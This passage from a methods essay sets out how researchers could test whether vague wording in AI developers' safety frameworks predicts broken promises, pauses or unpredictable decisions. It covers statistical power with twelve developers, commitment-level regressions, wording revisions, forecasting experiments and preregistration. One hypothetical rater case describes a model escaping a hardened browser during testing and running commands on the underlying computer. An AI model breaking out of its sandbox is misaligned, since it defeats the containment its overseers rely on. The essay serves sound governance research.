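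If such delays count as pauses, the pausers rank first, second, fourth and fifth. Only 4 of the 495 possible groups of four have ranks with a sum this low, so the result looks even less like chance. But one overlooked event could easily remove it. Small developers can delay models without anyone reporting it, and a researcher would have to check them all. If only training pauses count, and Cohere, in last place, turned out to have had one, then 53 of the 220 possible groups of three, or 24 percent, would rank at least as high as the pausers.

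The choice of score matters as much. The overall score covers many subjects unrelated to pausing, and measures more closely related to pausing give weaker results.

| Measure | Position of Anthropic and OpenAI | Chance that two random developers do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Overall framework score, 12 developers | First and second | 1 in 66 (1.5%) |
| SaferAI criterion on halting development | Joint first with Meta and xAI | 6 in 66 (9%) |
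| METR's list of frameworks with conditions for halting development | Among the eight | 28 in 66 (42%) |
| Overall framework score, five leading developers only | First and second | 1 in 10 (10%) |

The last row deals with the most serious problem, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI also build some of the most capable models and so tend to reach thresholds first. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws in the first half of 2026, and no one would expect every developer on the list to match that. It is fairer to compare the two firms with developers whose models might also have reached a threshold. Stelling and colleagues name five developers as leading in capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If Google DeepMind were the only other developer with a model close to a threshold, the chance would be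 1 in 3.

Capable developers may also write longer and firmer frameworks because regulators and journalists watch them more closely. Capability would then lead to both the high score and the pause, so the two would go together even if no developer ever consulted its framework. The 1-in-66 result can't rule out this explanation.

### What a sample of twelve can detect

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a relationship that exists. Suppose a researcher scores each of the 12 developers for vagueness, records an outcome for each, such as the share of its checkable promises that it broke, and computes the correlation between the two. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, which would be strong for a measure of this kind.

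Correlations don't follow a bell curve in small samples, but a standard transformation brings them close to one:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a correlation of 0.5, $z$ is 0.549. With 12 developers the standard error is $1/\sqrt{9}$, or 0.333, so the expected estimate is about 1.65 standard errors above zero. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level requires 1.96, so the estimate has to land at least 0.31 standard errors above its expected value. This happens about 38 percent of the time, so the test would miss a real and strong relationship more often than not.

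To reach the usual target of 80 percent power, the expected estimate has to be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors above zero. Multiplying by the standard error of 0.333 gives a Fisher $z$ of 0.934, which corresponds to a true correlation of 0.73. Vagueness would have to account for about half of the variation in outcomes between developers ($0.73^2$ is 0.53), which seems unlikely when capability, competition and management also affect outcomes.

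| Developers | True correlation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3 | 15% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 12 | 0.73 | 80% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 29 | 0.5 | 80% |

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments and developers negotiated a commitment to publish a framework. Twenty companies have signed it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but the test would still be too weak even if all of them published one.

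Low power also makes a positive result misleading. With 12 developers, a correlation has to be at least 0.57 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.5, every significant positive result will overstate it. Reporting a range is better. An observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.83, which includes both no relationship and a very strong one.

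Seven of the 12 developers score between 10 and 20 percent, while Anthropic and OpenAI score far above the rest, so an ordinary correlation would depend mostly on those two. Using ranks reduces their influence but doesn't add information. The researcher should also control for model capability, but this lowers the test's power further, to about 34 percent if the remaining correlation is still 0.5.

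More developers won't appear soon, so a better test has to get more than one observation from each.

### Single commitments

One way is to score each commitment separately. The data are the individual promises in every framework, each with its own vagueness score. The label is whether the developer kept the promise, broke it or dropped it, or whether nobody can determine which. The comparison is between vague and specific promises by the same developer:

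$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_i + \beta V_{ij} + \gamma_{k(j)}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that developer $i$ breaks promise $j$, and $V_{ij}$ is how vague the promise is. The term $\alpha_i$ is developer $i$'s baseline, which accounts for how capable its models are, how closely outsiders watch it and how careful it generally is. The term $\gamma_{k(j)}$ is a baseline for each kind of promise, because some kinds are easier than others both to word precisely and to keep. For example, both are easier for a promise to publish a test result than for a promise to prevent theft.

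Promises that come due regularly are the most useful because each due date provides another observation, if outsiders can find out what happened. Naver's framework specifies an evaluation every three months or whenever performance has increased sixfold, and G42 commits to an external audit every year. Pause rules are less useful because they apply only when a model reaches a threshold, and by METR's count a third of the developers have no rule about halting development.

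Promises by the same developer are not independent, because a company that breaks one may be more likely to break others. Suppose 12 developers make 15 checkable promises each. The 180 promises are worth roughly

$$\frac{180}{1 + (15-1)\,\rho_V\,\rho_K}$$

independent ones, where $\rho_V$ is how similar the promises in one framework are in vagueness and $\rho_K$ is how similar their outcomes are, both from 0 to 1. If $\rho_V$ is 0.3 and $\rho_K$ is 0.2, the answer is about 98. That would give about 85 percent power to detect a correlation of 0.3, compared with 15 percent for a test on 12 whole frameworks. If every framework were equally vague throughout, $\rho_V$ would be 1 and the 180 promises would be worth only about 47.

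The regression's standard errors must account for this grouping by developer. The usual correction tends to make them too small when there are only a dozen groups. A safer check is to shuffle the vagueness scores among each developer's own promises several thousand times and count how often the shuffled data show a relationship as strong as the real one. The shuffling should swap scores only between promises of the same kind, or it will undo the adjustment for kind.

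The main threat to the test is missing labels, because the promises labeled "cannot be determined" will mostly be the vague ones that the test is about. The researcher can reduce this problem by measuring the same practice at every developer, regardless of what each one promised. For example, the researcher can check whether outsiders tested the safeguards before each release, even if a developer wrote only that it "may" invite them.

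### Wording changes by one developer

Developers revise their frameworks, so researchers can compare the same company under two texts. Stelling and colleagues document changes at two developers.

| Developer and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | Committed to it | No such commitment |
| xAI, contacting law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "may notify" |
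| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | Gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, who reviews decisions | Named three internal councils | "appropriate governance function" |

The data for this design are every dated version of a framework, and the label is again a practice that the researcher can measure under both versions, because a switch to "may" would by itself lower a count of breaches. The comparison is between the practices whose wording changed and those whose wording stayed the same:

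$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{changed}} - B_{\text{changed}}) - (A_{\text{unchanged}} - B_{\text{unchanged}})$$

where $B$ and $A$ are how often the developer followed the practice before and after the revision. Suppose a developer had outsiders test its safeguards for 8 of 10 models before it weakened that promise and 5 of 10 afterwards, a drop of 30 percentage points. Practices with unchanged wording dropped from 9 in 10 to 8 in 10. The estimated effect is then −20 points, since the developer was becoming less careful anyway.

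The main threat is that a developer may decide to change its practice before it changes its wording. If it has already decided to stop outside testing, for example, it would naturally remove the promise to do it. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, released in July, exceeds the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capabilities. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the thresholds disappeared for that reason, but the timing shows why a researcher should check when the practice changed as well as when the text did. If the practice changed first, the new wording didn't cause it. Weaker wording could still be a useful warning sign if it regularly came before weaker practice.

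Developers may also weaken the same promise around the same time. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. If they were responding to the same competition, no similar developer with an unchanged pledge is left to compare them with.

### Forecasts with and without the framework

Stelling and colleagues write that vague commitments "make it difficult to predict company decisions". Researchers can test this claim by asking people to predict those decisions.

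The data are forecasts about upcoming events, such as whether a developer will announce by June 30 that a model has reached the highest capability level in its framework. Every forecaster gets the same summary of the developer's models and past conduct. Half of them, chosen at random, also get the framework. The label is what the developer then does, and the comparison is between the two groups' Brier scores, the average squared errors used earlier to grade predictions about disclosed risks:

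$$\text{Gain} = \text{Brier}_{\text{without}} - \text{Brier}_{\text{with}}$$

If a vagueness score is valid, the gain should be smaller for developers whose frameworks it rates as vague. Suppose forecasters who haven't read the frameworks give each of two developers a 40 percent chance of making the announcement, and both make it. The squared error is 0.36 for each. Forecasters who read one developer's specific framework might say 70 percent, which lowers the error to 0.09, a gain of 0.27. Those who read the other's vague framework might say 45 percent, which lowers the error to 0.30, a gain of 0.06.

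This design doesn't require judging whether a promise was broken, and it works for promises that say "may". It also separates what the text adds from what everyone already knows about the company. A third group could get a different developer's framework with the names changed, to check that the benefit comes from the content and not just from having more to read.

The main threat to the test is that some developers are easy to predict without their frameworks. If a company never pauses, forecasters will predict that whether or not they have read its framework, so even a very specific text will barely improve their forecasts. The researcher should therefore choose questions on which the group without the framework is unsure. Language models could make the forecasts cheaply, but only for events after their training data end. Adding forecasters reduces the noise in each average forecast, but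 two hundred people predicting ten decisions still provide only ten outcomes.

### The same cases for every framework

Most developers have never faced a decision like OpenAI's over Astra, so their records can't show how their frameworks would apply to one. Researchers can instead ask raters to judge the same events under each of the 12 frameworks, as Dong and colleagues did with campus controversies and speech policies.

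A case might read: "In testing, a model broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. The developer tightened its security and continued some of the training." Each rater reads one framework and judges whether it permits what the developer did. With 12 frameworks, 10 cases and 30 raters for each framework, the study would collect 3,600 verdicts. It would then test whether frameworks with higher vagueness scores produce more disagreement among raters, as measured by DELTA. Because raters apply every framework to the same cases, a developer with weaker models no longer gets a clean record just because it has never reached a threshold.

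The cases should describe what the model did and leave out the developer's conclusions, since raters might defer to them. They should also leave out the developer's labels, because a term like "Critical" has a defined meaning in OpenAI's framework but may have a different meaning, or none, in another.

Two real events can show whether the method works. Raters judge each release under the framework its developer had in force at the time. They should disagree more about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, where the company called its framework's wording ambiguous, than about xAI's release of a model that exceeded a numeric limit. If they don't, the researcher should fix the cases or the instructions before comparing frameworks.

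The main threat is again that a clear rule can be weak, so the study should report both how often raters thought each framework permitted the conduct and how much they disagreed. An overall comparison would still have only 12 frameworks, so most of the evidence would have to come from comparing individual rules, as in the commitment design.

### Decisions to make before looking at outcomes

With a small sample, researchers have many chances to find what they expect, often without noticing. Their main protection is to decide how to run the test before they see the outcomes.

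The most basic requirement is to score the version of a policy that was in force before the event. The 1-in-66 example fails this requirement. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, months before the pauses. The study therefore never scored the text in force during the delay that Lotz (2026) reported in November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Ratings can also change quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* ranked xAI above Meta in December 2025, but the July 2026 edition ranked Meta fourth and xAI seventh. A researcher should save a dated copy of each version and match each event to the text that applied on the day of the decision.

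Scorers should also not know what the companies later did. Someone who remembers that a company broke a promise may find its wording more evasive. An assistant should replace company names and other terms that identify the developer, such as "Responsible Scaling Policy". In this respect, people who don't follow the industry would be better scorers than experts. If a language model does the scoring, its training data should end before the events, because it may be able to identify the developer even from an anonymized framework.

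The people who code the outcomes should not be the ones who score the texts, and they should not see the vagueness scores. At least two people should score each text independently and report how often they agreed before they discussed their differences. Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score each criterion first and others review the result, and they revised the scores until little disagreement remained. This probably improved the scores, but readers can't tell how much another team's scores might differ.

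Before collecting outcomes, the researcher should register the analysis by filing a dated plan in a public registry. The plan should name the score, the outcome and the expected direction, and specify what counts as a pause and how to treat overlapping ones. Without a plan, someone could test three ratings against four outcomes and report only the best result. If the 12 tests were independent and none of the relationships were real, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46 percent. These tests would overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still far above 5 percent.

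The plan also has to specify which document to score when a developer has both a voluntary framework and a legal one. Anthropic had both when Stelling and colleagues scored it, and they chose the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. That makes sense for describing what Anthropic says it will do, but for an alleged violation of California's law, the researcher should score the document the developer published to comply with that law. For pauses, the researcher should score the document that sets out what happens when a model reaches a threshold.

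With so few developers, the choice of document could decide the result. Suppose Anthropic's legal document scored low enough to put the company sixth, with OpenAI first. Their ranks would add up to seven. Two developers picked at random would have a total that low or lower in 9 of the 66 possible pairs, or 14 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent if the two companies ranked first and second. The researcher should name one document for the main analysis, run the test again with the other, and publish both results.

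Publishing the scoring rules in advance lets developers improve their scores by changing their wording, without changing what they do.
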